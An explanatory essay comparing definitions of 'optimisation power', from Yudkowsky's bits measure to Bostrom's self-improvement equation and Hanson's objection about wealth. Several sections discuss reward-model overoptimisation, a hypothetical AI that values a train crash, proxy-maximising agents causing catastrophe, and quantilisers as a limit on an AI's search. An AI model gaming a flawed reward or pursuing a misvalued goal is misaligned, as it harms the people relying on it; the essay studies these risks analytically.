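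The defender of the measure suggested a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room with and without the robot and records what happens each time. This replaces the builder's opinion with a frequency, but small probabilities take many trials to establish. If the room never became tidy by itself in a hundred trials, that would show only that the chance is probably below about 3%, which means a score of at least 5 bits. Nobody could run such an experiment on an AI's effect on world history, so that score would rest on a model of what would have happened without the AI.

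### Ten million identical bits

A system's score doesn't depend on how it reached its outcome, so a result that wealth or authority made easy scores the same as if it had taken great skill. One commenter described two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits.

Commenters on the forum post *How to measure optimisation power* raised several versions of this problem. One observed that it is trivial to find the number that must be added to another to reach a required sum, while finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can be extremely hard. But if we choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a correct answer to either gets the same score.

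Another critic said that a program that blindly tries every possibility would get the highest possible score. The post's author replied that it wouldn't if it had a deadline. If people will destroy an AI unless it produces something within a year, a search that takes a century achieves nothing. The score applies to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, not to an algorithm in the abstract. The critic largely accepted this.

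One example comes from a commenter called Toby, under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose a program has to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 2^9,999,999 chance of success, so a program that prints ten million zeros scores 9,999,999 bits.

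Now suppose the digits have to form a music file that plays a nice song. Many more strings qualify, so producing one counts as fewer bits of optimisation. But a few lines of code can print ten million zeros, whereas composing a good song takes a great deal of intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that the string of zeros seems easy because people see at once that a short program will produce it. It would be the harder problem for a mind that could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong". He treats the impressiveness of a solution as a more complicated notion that has to account for how people search. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, did their work only once, though the machine had to optimise every game separately. Toby's example still shows that a high score on one task is poor evidence of intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he doesn't equate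 intelligence with the number of bits achieved in an arbitrary domain.

The result also depends on the default. Suppose the default is whatever a computer would print if someone fed it a random program. Very short programs can print ten million zeros, so that string would come up comparatively often and might score only about a hundred bits. A good song takes a longer program, so it would probably score far more than the zeros, reversing the earlier order.

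### Counting how much better an outcome is

The measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better, in which case there would be little reason to fear the AI. A commenter attributed this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

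Yudkowsky rejected average utility as a measure of optimisation strength because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 doesn't change the preferences they represent, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. We therefore can't compare the strength of two systems with different goals by their average utilities alone.

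MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to account for utilities while still measuring optimisation in bits. They measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculated what fraction of the default average utility came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose the eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7. The two best outcomes contribute 13 of the total 28, so the second-best outcome now scores −log₂(13/28), or about 1.1 bits.

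The score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero gives the second-best outcome a score of almost exactly 2 bits. Every possible outcome is then about a thousand units above the worst, so the differences between them hardly count. By MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, the score approaches Yudkowsky's figure as the added outcome gets worse. They are wrong to say that a bad enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but right that an impossible outcome shouldn't affect it.

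A commenter proposed no longer measuring optimisation in bits. One option is to count how many standard deviations the result lies above the default average. Another is to divide the gain in average utility by the largest possible gain, if there is a best possible outcome. In the example, the default average is 3.5 and the maximum is 7, so a result of 6 lies about 1.1 standard deviations above the default and achieves 71% of the possible gain. Rescaling the utilities changes neither figure.

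The researcher John Wentworth proposed a different link between utility and bits, based on description length. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things and long ones to improbable things. Wentworth builds a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable and so get shorter descriptions. Maximising average utility is then equivalent to minimising average description length. For example, a builder who turns a pile of timber into a house moves the world into a state with a short description.

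In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's version, each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and their descriptions take about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. Moving from the worst to the best saves 2 bits. But if the utilities are 0, 10 and 20, which express the same preferences, the same move saves 20 bits. The number of bits saved is just the difference in utility, so it depends on the scale chosen for utility. One commenter suggested that real systems might have a meaningful scale, set by how large a difference has to be before they act on it, but nobody in the discussion knew how to find it.

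### Six conditions that lead back to utility

In their follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a utility-based measure to meet six conditions. It should change smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change. It should stay the same if all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number, or if a constant is added to them. The score should be zero when average utility is the same as by default, and an action that produces higher average utility should always score higher. A half-and-half mixture of two actions should score halfway between them, and likewise for other mixtures. An informal seventh condition was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird".

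MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is average utility, with the default average as its zero and any unit. By the condition about mixtures, each outcome has its own score, and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. The outcome scores must also rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so the scores are the original utilities on a new scale.

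MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result "moderately strong evidence" against the existence of a good measure. It is not quite a proof, because a clever choice of unit might still reveal something new.

The result doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's measure, which violates three of the conditions. It isn't continuous, it gives a positive score when nothing has changed, and it can give the worse of two actions a higher score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an average utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and the best has an average utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits, because the measure gives extra weight to rare successes.

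The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about mixtures. His measure starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an average utility at least as high, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. A system that changes a great deal without improving anything scores zero.

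To measure disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a room has a 50% chance of being tidy by default. In Garrabrant's version, a robot that raises this to 90% scores about 0.74 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores 2.3. This score has no upper limit as the robot approaches certainty, whereas Yudkowsky's average score rises only from 0.9 to 0.99, and reaches 1 at certainty. With an extra term for actions that make things worse, Garrabrant's version satisfies the other five conditions.

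MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also questioned their own project. They suggested that utility functions may already measure optimisation as directly as anything can, or that the right concept may need only an ordering, as Altair believes. They thought a search for a measure might go better if it started from a specific use.

### Strength as a dial

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI whose values differ slightly from people's values optimises harder and harder. It therefore treats optimising power as a variable that a theorist can set, and does not try to infer it from results.

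An optimiser can be defined as a rule that takes a default probability distribution over states of the world, a value for each state, and a number k, the optimising power, and produces a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the average value, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose value is close to the highest possible.

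Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e to the power of k times its value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. We can apply it to another of their examples, an AI that controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is best, diverting either one causes a delay, and diverting both causes a crash. The AI correctly values the three states without a crash at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but wrongly values the crash at 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 31% at k = 1, to 70% at k = 10, and to over 99.9% at k = 100. A certain crash would score only 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because there are only four outcomes.

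The number k can't be used to compare different kinds of optimiser. Cross and colleagues also describe an optimiser that goes straight to a best state whenever k is above zero, so at k = 0.01 it outperforms a Boltzmann optimiser at k = 100. Even for Boltzmann optimisers, doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling k, which is Wentworth's rescaling problem. In the part of their paper that includes the railway, Cross and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the worst imaginable value to 0 and the best to 1.

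*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a similar parameter, which it calls optimisation pressure. At low values the agent stays close to the uninformed policies, and higher values let it move further from them to pursue a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The paper proves that however little information people give the agent about their goals, some proxy will improve on present performance if they limit the agent's capabilities enough. But unless they supply an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe.

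Both dials are useful for studying how the effects of a wrong goal change with the strength of optimisation, but neither measures how strong any existing AI is. In Cross and colleagues' definition, a high enough k always brings the world close to the agent's favourite state, whatever that state is and whatever means the agent has.

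## What else is called optimisation power?

Yudkowsky's score in bits measures how things turned out, whereas a theorist chooses the value of Cross and colleagues' k beforehand. Writers on AI also use "optimisation power" for the work that goes into a search, the speed of optimisation, and the effort spent on making an AI more intelligent. One of these can rise while another falls, so we can't learn much from a forecast that optimisation power will grow until we know which one the forecaster means.

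### The work put into a search

Yudkowsky's score leaves out search effort. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that people usually judge a search method by the cost of a solution, the time it takes to find, or the number of trials. Another commenter compared a single hill with a mountain range. A program that only moves uphill will reach the top of the hill, but it may get stuck on a minor peak in the range. If the two landscapes are the same size, reaching the highest point scores the same number of bits in both, although the range needs a better program. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which depends on who is searching.

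A later commenter, on rereading the essay, admitted confusing power with effort for years. In the commenter's view, an observer can see a mind's power in its effects on the world without knowing how it searches. Effort, sometimes called "optimisation pressure", depends heavily on the searcher. It might be the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses.

An AI can put in enormous effort and still get a tiny score. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the energy of a whole star) to power endless checks that nobody has tricked it. The coin had a 50% chance of not coming up heads anyway, so the AI can't score more than 1 bit.

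For a blind search, we can calculate how the score depends on effort. Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it rates highest. In the reward model's ordering, a single answer scores 1.44 bits on average by chance. The best of 256 answers averages 8.8 bits and the best of 512 averages 9.8, so each further bit takes about twice as many answers. A cleverer searcher might get the same score in a handful of attempts.

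*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses "optimization pressure" in this sense. According to the paper, choosing the best of n answers can shift the distribution of answers by only a limited amount, whichever reward model is used. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6.6 bits for 256 answers, so the pressure at a given n is the same for all reward models.

The same pressure can help or harm, depending on how well the reward model's ranking of outputs matches what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a system with five possible outputs and a flawed score that ranks a bad output highest. Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. As selection intensifies, it rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the bad output is selected nearly every time.

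In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with real language models. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the experiment, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original model, then declined.

### Optimisation per unit of time

Dovetail's *Optimization* defines optimisation power as optimisation per unit time, just as power in physics is energy per unit time. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to treat Dovetail's statements about optimisation as the group's own opinion, so the definition is a proposal about terminology.

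Suppose two programs each find a one-in-a-million solution, worth 19.9 bits, and one takes a second while the other takes a day. They score the same on Yudkowsky's measure, but the faster program has 86,400 times as much power in Dovetail's sense.

The rate of optimisation can fall even when the computer does the same amount of work each second. If the language model writes one answer per second, going from the best of 256 answers to the best of 512 takes 256 seconds and gains about one bit. The next bit takes 512 seconds, so the rate halves with every bit.

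A rate also resolves a puzzle that another commenter raised under *Measuring Optimization Power*. A machine that solves a toy with eight equally likely positions, only one of which counts as solved, scores 3 bits. If it then solves a second toy, its total is 6 bits, although it is no better at solving toys than before. If each toy takes a minute, the rate is 3 bits per minute however many toys the machine solves. The commenter instead suggested calling the total the "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score on one occasion. However, this "pressure" measures the result achieved, whereas in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* pressure depends only on the number of attempts.

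The rate can miss the optimisation done by systems that keep things as they are. Once the thermostat has brought the room to 20 degrees, the room moves no further up the ordering, so the rate drops to zero even though the heater is still running. To count this as optimisation, we have to include the cooling the thermostat prevents, which again requires a default distribution.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* likens optimisation to potential energy, because it is in some sense a potential to change the future, and asks how people might contain that potential within a limited domain. Power in this sense is closer to a president's power than to a number of bits per second.

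### Effort spent on improving an AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase another meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers how quickly an AI of roughly human ability might become far more capable. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power here is the effort people or machines apply to making an AI system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If the system does some of this work itself, any gain in its intelligence also increases the optimisation power, which can speed up the next gain.

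In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) writes the model as a formula in which the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and outside researchers contribute a constant amount. Suppose the AI's intelligence starts at 100 on an arbitrary scale. The researchers supply 20 units of effort a year, and the AI supplies a tenth of its intelligence, or 10 units at first. If each point of intelligence takes one unit of effort, the AI starts by gaining 30 points a year. After about three years it reaches 200 and begins to contribute more than the researchers do, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. After 20 years it reaches about 2,000, compared with 500 if only the researchers had contributed.

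Suppose instead that the optimisation power needed to gain each point rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence. The AI still starts by gaining 30 points a year, but after 20 years it has reached only about 460. By then, optimisation power has more than doubled, from 30 units a year to 66, while the rate of improvement has fallen by about half, to 14 points a year. In the long run, the rate settles at 10 points a year.

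If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence instead, the equation gives infinite intelligence after about five and a half years. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, but the result shows how much the forecast depends on recalcitrance.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance is likely to rise. Predicting the world is an important part of intelligence, and an AI that works only on itself would run into limits on how well it can predict. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it can't get new data without interacting with the world. These limits are real, but their existence doesn't establish how far an AI of human ability would be from reaching them. Benthall also accepts that an AI could obtain better hardware and data, and that how hard this would be depends on its surroundings.

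Benthall points out that Bostrom's equation is hard to test because Bostrom provides no units. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a forum post, argues that Bostrom's definition of optimisation power is empty because it relies only on the equation. For example, doubling both optimisation power and recalcitrance would leave every prediction unchanged. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman makes the model more definite by assuming that intelligence is a type of optimisation power, so that both have the same units. This is mathematically convenient, but it assumes that the effort going into a system and the ability that comes out of it are the same kind of thing.

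*Superintelligence 6* also gives a reason to doubt that feedback would soon become strong. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, this saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI would have to help with far more of the work of improving itself before the feedback mattered much.

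### Power in, products out

The idea of dividing progress into effort and results already appeared in a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008), Yudkowsky described the history of life as a history of "optimization power in, and optimized products out". Natural selection exerted a roughly constant pressure, but its products appeared faster and faster because some innovations opened the way to others. The same essay describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space. "Power" therefore sometimes means what goes into the process and sometimes what the process can achieve.

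Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to break with this history. Natural selection doesn't usually redesign itself, and human inventors still have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite itself would use its improvements to make further improvements. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) and the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky compared this to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to how far someone has already pushed it. The distance then rises exponentially, rather than in a straight line as it would with a constant push. Bostrom later put the same feedback into his equation.

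Hanson replied that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully. He also doubted that innovations in how people think explained the great accelerations of the past. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, for instance, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

Even without such feedback, effort can be a poor guide to results. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would need 57 layers to sustain a chain reaction. The 57th layer took no more work than the 56th, but once it was in place the physicists could withdraw the control rods far enough for the radiation to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests that steady pressure in human evolution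 similarly produced a rush of improvements when each one led to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he made the size of such returns the central question, asking how much additional thinking an AI would gain by using its thinking to develop better hardware and better designs for minds.

None of this measures how strongly an AI steers the world. Before the crossover, most of the optimisation power in Bostrom's equation comes from people. If a thousand engineers spend a year improving a chess program, they apply a lot of optimisation power to it, but the program still influences only its chess games.

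### A setting in a model

Cross and colleagues suggest that k might increase as an AI improves itself, which makes k sound like the intelligence in Bostrom's equation. But by their definition, a large enough k also guarantees that the world will end up close to the AI's favourite state, as long as the starting distribution gives every state a nonzero probability.

Given this guarantee, the question becomes one about an AI's values rather than its power. Cross and colleagues call an AI's values catastrophic if raising k without limit brings human value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting distribution and whichever kind of optimiser the AI is. They then ask how close an AI's values can be to people's and still be catastrophic.

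If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single mistake in the AI's values can be catastrophic. The AI could agree with people about 999,999 states out of a million and give the highest value to the one they consider worst. When states vary continuously, as the positions of atoms in a box do, some catastrophic set of values will pass the test of agreement however strict it is. The proof adds a spike of high value at the state people like least, too narrow for the test to detect.

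An AI can go wrong even if it values all the right things. In another of their examples, an AI running a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also admit that the spike isn't particularly natural.

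The results also depend on the AI being able to reach its favourite state. In the railway example, the AI controls both switches, so it can cause the crash it values most. Suppose a signaller stops one of the trains 99 times out of 100 when the AI tries to divert both. The chance of a crash is now at most 1%, however well the AI plans. This AI doesn't meet the definition of an optimiser, because no value of k makes the crash nearly certain. A theorist could get round this by listing only the outcomes the AI can secure, but the list would then depend on the AI's position at the railway as well as its skill.

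*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also has a setting that works like k. Its rule rewards a high score but penalises moving away from the original distribution, and a higher setting weakens the penalty. The best distribution under this rule is the one a Boltzmann optimiser would produce. As the setting rises, the true reward climbs to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at a setting of 20. When a method could choose only from a limited family of distributions, the true reward ended at 0.60 with the same flawed score, but fell as low as 0.04 with a different flaw. The outcome therefore depends on the available options and the particular error, as well as on the setting. According to the paper, the rule doesn't model how much computation it takes to train a neural network, so we can't convert a setting of 20 into a number of computer chips.

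### Optimising an AI and optimising by an AI

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it scores better on some task. The training process is the optimiser, and the network is what it optimises. This optimisation is separate from what the finished network does to the world. A weather-forecasting network might take an enormous amount of training, but it produces forecasts rather than acting to change the weather.

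Yudkowsky's account of evolution in the 2008 debate has the same structure. Heavy optimisation of a creature can produce a strong optimiser, but it often doesn't. Cats are the product of millions of years of selection, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies, so cats' brains have had little cumulative effect on the world. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other does. The same process produced humans, who can design complicated machines in an afternoon.

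The forum user mesaoptimizer warns against confusing the loose idea of "optimization pressure" with the updates that training makes to a network. The user admits to making this mistake dozens of times, and suspects that Yudkowsky made at least one similar mistake that left him too pessimistic about humanity's chances.

The distinction also matters for practical advice. Developers who are told to avoid putting extreme optimisation pressure on an AI might respond by training it less. But a lightly trained AI could still do great harm if its developers let it search through billions of plans and carry out the best one. To prevent that, they have to limit the AI's own search.

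Cross and colleagues point to one way of doing this, the quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from some top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one it can find. If it picks from the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was by default. For example, a disastrous action with a default chance of one in a million would have at most a one in 100,000 chance. This limit holds however much computation went into training the system, as long as the system actually chooses this way.

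Confusing the two kinds of optimisation can make a weak argument look valid. Suppose someone argues:

1. Developers will apply more and more optimisation power to their AI systems.
2. The more optimisation power there is, the more surely the world ends up in states that the optimiser favours.
3. Future AI systems will therefore move the world more and more surely towards the states they favour.

The first premise is about the effort developers put into an AI. The second is true of Cross and colleagues' k, but k applies to a system that is already optimising the world. If the phrase has the first meaning throughout, the second premise is false, because developers could train the weather forecaster for another year without moving the world towards anything the forecaster favours. If it has the second meaning throughout, the first premise assumes most of what the argument has to prove.

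The missing premise is that further training, of the kind developers will do, makes AI systems better at choosing actions that bring about particular outcomes in the world. This is much more plausible for an AI rewarded for completing long tasks on a computer than for one rewarded for accurate forecasts. *Agents are dangerous*, another page by Dovetail, gives a reason to expect this skill to extend beyond the tasks used in training. An ideal agent has a general method of search, so it can optimise anything that its model of the world covers. But Dovetail says it is very unclear how far this applies to systems that only roughly resemble an ideal agent, which is the most that anyone could expect training to produce.

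Even with this premise, the conclusion also needs the assumption that a system that plans well will have its plans carried out. The forecaster's developers could retrain it to plan flood defences, and it might become extremely good at this. Whether any river changed course would still depend on who read the plans and whether they had the equipment to carry them out.

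## Why does the measure also count wealth and position?

If the flood-defence plans change a river's course, the result scores the same number of bits whether the AI planned brilliantly or the government had enough bulldozers to make a mediocre plan work. Robin Hanson raised this problem in 2008 in the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand, so it wasn't clear how they differed from what Yudkowsky was measuring. Patel raised the objection again in 2026, using Stalin and Trump as examples.

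Hanson was right about the measure, because it doesn't depend on how an outcome came about. One forum writer remarked that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. The writer didn't consider this a fault, since the aim was to measure how powerful a system is in practice. But Yudkowsky had presented the number as the foundation of his view of intelligence, and a measure of intelligence shouldn't increase just because someone becomes king.

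### Two buttons and a taco

The simplest case is the pair of buttons from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Suppose that without the buttons, the best possible world had a 1 in 2^100 chance of occurring, and something at least as good as a taco had a 1 in 8 chance. Pressing the first button would then score 100 bits, and pressing the second would score 3.

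We could instead treat the buttons as part of the circumstances, so that the default is a person who presses one at random. The best possible world then has a 1 in 2 chance, so choosing it scores 1 bit. Choosing the taco scores 0, because both outcomes are at least as good as a taco. One bit seems about right for a choice between two labelled buttons, and the other 99 are due to whoever built the first one. So we can exclude the builder's contribution from the measure only if we decide beforehand to include the buttons in the default.

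The critic who came up with the button example also pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If all conceivable outcomes count equally, getting the taco scores the same in both places. A default that reflects local conditions captures this difference. Suppose someone who wanders at random for an afternoon has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a taco in Berkeley and a 1 in a million chance in the desert. Getting the taco then scores 6 bits in Berkeley and almost 20 in the desert.

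These figures are a better guide to how hard the task was, but not to how clever anyone is. The same person would probably succeed in Berkeley and fail in the desert, and a traveller who phones for a helicopter gets almost 20 bits for having a phone and a credit card. The critic concluded that finding the right default was "the entire problem", because stating how likely a taco is by default requires stating what makes some tasks easier than others. One reply was to ask what the same part of the system would do in other environments. For example, putting the traveller in a desert without a phone would show how much the phone had contributed.

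Another commenter compared someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 with someone who had the million all along and did nothing. The first person seems to deserve a higher score, and gets one if the default is what would have happened anyway. But this default removes credit only for having money. If the second person spends the million on a clinic that nobody else would have built, the clinic still counts in full towards their score.

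### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that optimisation power is only one ingredient of intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to hit small targets in many domains while using few resources. *Optimization* had already suggested calculating efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. An established AI researcher had once proposed rating AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because using more resources should lower a system's rating, not raise it. By his standard, evolution is stupid because it needed a whole planet's ecosystem and billions of years to produce its designs.

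Requiring success in many domains excludes a chess program, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection, because money is also useful in many domains. A billionaire can commission a dam, a beehive and a chess computer. The answer to Hanson therefore depends entirely on dividing by resources.

Hanson replied that the division made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky admitted that it was handwaving. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably better designed.

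A blind search gives a baseline for comparing the two minds. If each operation tests one random candidate, the best of a trillion candidates averages about 41 bits and the best of two trillion about 42. The first mind did no better than a blind search. To average 80 bits, a blind search would need about 300 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

A forum commenter noticed a different fault: if someone is already so rich that more money makes little difference, receiving another million would lower their ratio without making them any stupider. Another commenter replied that only the resources a task needs should count. A problem that someone can solve for $5 still costs $5 if they are a millionaire. This fixes the ratio for money, but makes it depend entirely on which resources a task uses up.

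### Hanson's production function

Hanson's alternative was a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a particular task depends on all the inputs. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on its land, labour and machinery. Economists can ask how much the harvest would grow if the farm had slightly more of one input and the same amount of the others.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* arrives at the Cobb–Douglas production function, a common type that raises each input to some power and multiplies the results. Its inputs are an AI's software and hardware, but suppose instead that they are skill and money, and that output is the square root of their product. Someone with 4 units of skill and 100 of money produces 20 units of output, and so does someone with 100 units of skill and 4 of money, so we can't tell from their output who is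 more skilled. Another unit of skill would add about 2.4 to the first person's output but only 0.1 to the second's. Someone with no money would produce nothing, however skilled they were.

A production function improves on division because it doesn't assume that twice the resources should yield twice the result. It also shows why we can't credit skill with a fixed share of an achievement, since what skill adds depends on the money available. But to use one, we need a list of inputs and an amount for each. Economists have studied how people's output varies with IQ under ordinary conditions. Hanson admitted that even this is hard, and that he didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems and tasks.

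Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the inputs. Economists usually add up unlike things by their market prices, but that relies on hedge funds to value them, and if the hedge funds are stupid, the prices will be wrong. Prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets them. Information is particularly hard to measure, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and nobody knows how much of a resource a writer consumes by drawing on a thousand memories for an essay.

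Looking inside the mind doesn't settle the matter either. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory might really be twice as useful, or the mind might be bad at using its processor.

Yudkowsky would settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Evolution has had 3.85 billion years and, by his estimate, the chance to run 10^44 experiments. Human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would do far better, so they rank above evolution, although we can't put a number on how far above. The ordering is only partial because if one mind does better on a small computer and another on a large one, neither ranks above the other. A commenter observed that a mind may work best with a certain amount of resources, and that a person with ten times as many memories might just be overwhelmed.

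### Means that nobody uses up

Comparing systems with equal resources is a sensible way to isolate skill, since it amounts to a controlled experiment, but it is hard to decide which resources to equalise. Another commenter under the same essay proposed that something is a resource if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. Money and computing time fit this definition, but trust, legal authority and a favourable starting point often don't.

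Suppose a president vetoes a bill that had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing otherwise. The veto scores 10 bits and takes a minute. A campaigner also scores 10 bits by getting a similar bill dropped against the same odds, but this takes a year of full-time work, or about 120,000 minutes. By bits per minute, the president is about 120,000 times as intelligent as the campaigner. Dividing by the resources used makes Hanson's problem worse because a veto doesn't use up the presidency, so the calculation leaves the presidency out.

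Trust can even grow with use, because people who trust an adviser will act on advice without checking it, and if it turns out well, they will trust the adviser more next time. Starting points are even harder to count. A commenter under *Optimization* imagined people with the same genes growing up in the early 1900s and today, who could achieve very different things because of what others had discovered in the meantime. Someone asked in a later comment whether anyone could set a standard for judging whether a wagon in 1850 took better optimisation than a car in 1950, or only more of it. The period people live in isn't a resource they use up, so it can't be included in the division.

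An experimenter can avoid this problem by equalising every advantage, including those that aren't used up. Yudkowsky does something similar in passing when he says that a definition shouldn't rate a thing as highly intelligent if it couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". The experiment is hard to run on people, since we can't easily make the campaigner president for a week. It is more practical with AI systems, because a tester can give two of them the same tools, budget and permissions. The tester then learns which is better at using that particular position, though the other might do better in a different one.

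A second approach is to compare plans instead of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests this for cases in which we know each plan's likely consequences and how much the system values them. We calculate the fraction of possible plans that are at least as good as the one the system chose. If a billionaire and a shop assistant each have 1,024 possible plans for the year, and each chooses the best one, both score 10 bits. The billionaire may end the year with a new hospital and the assistant with a new bicycle, but the billionaire's money doesn't raise the score because it improves the other possible plans too.

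A forum commenter similarly defined intelligence as optimisation power with the set of available actions held constant. On this definition, someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the person in charge of it isn't more intelligent than someone who can't afford the bribe. The commenter conceded that, strictly speaking, a poor person can also tell a bank to transfer a million dollars, but the bank will refuse. Wealth therefore changes the results of actions as well as which actions are available, and a fair comparison has to hold both constant.

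Comparing plans has its own drawbacks. A prisoner with only two options can never score more than 1 bit, however clever they are. Someone also has to list the plans, and a skilled planner may think of one that isn't on the list. Yudkowsky wanted his definition to give credit for thinking of such plans. He noted that in real life a chess player could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand or shoot the opponent, and he called such moves creative.

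### Means that skill acquired earlier

One reader answered Hanson by describing wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence. People can buy an iPhone designed by clever engineers instead of designing a phone themselves. This explains why money produces unlikely results, but the intelligence belongs to the engineers, so an heir can buy the same phone as someone who built a business from nothing.

The reply is more convincing when whoever holds the money earned it through skill. Suppose two AI systems each control $10 million on Monday. The first made it by trading over the past year, starting with $1,000, and the second received it from its owner. If they spend it equally well, a comparison based on equal resources shows no difference between them. If the comparison starts a year earlier, the first system comes out far ahead because it turned $1,000 into $10 million, while the second was given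 its money.

Neither starting date is the correct one. The later date ignores the skill used to acquire the money, while the earlier date brings in more luck. For example, this system may be the only one of ten thousand trading systems that made a series of risky bets and never lost.

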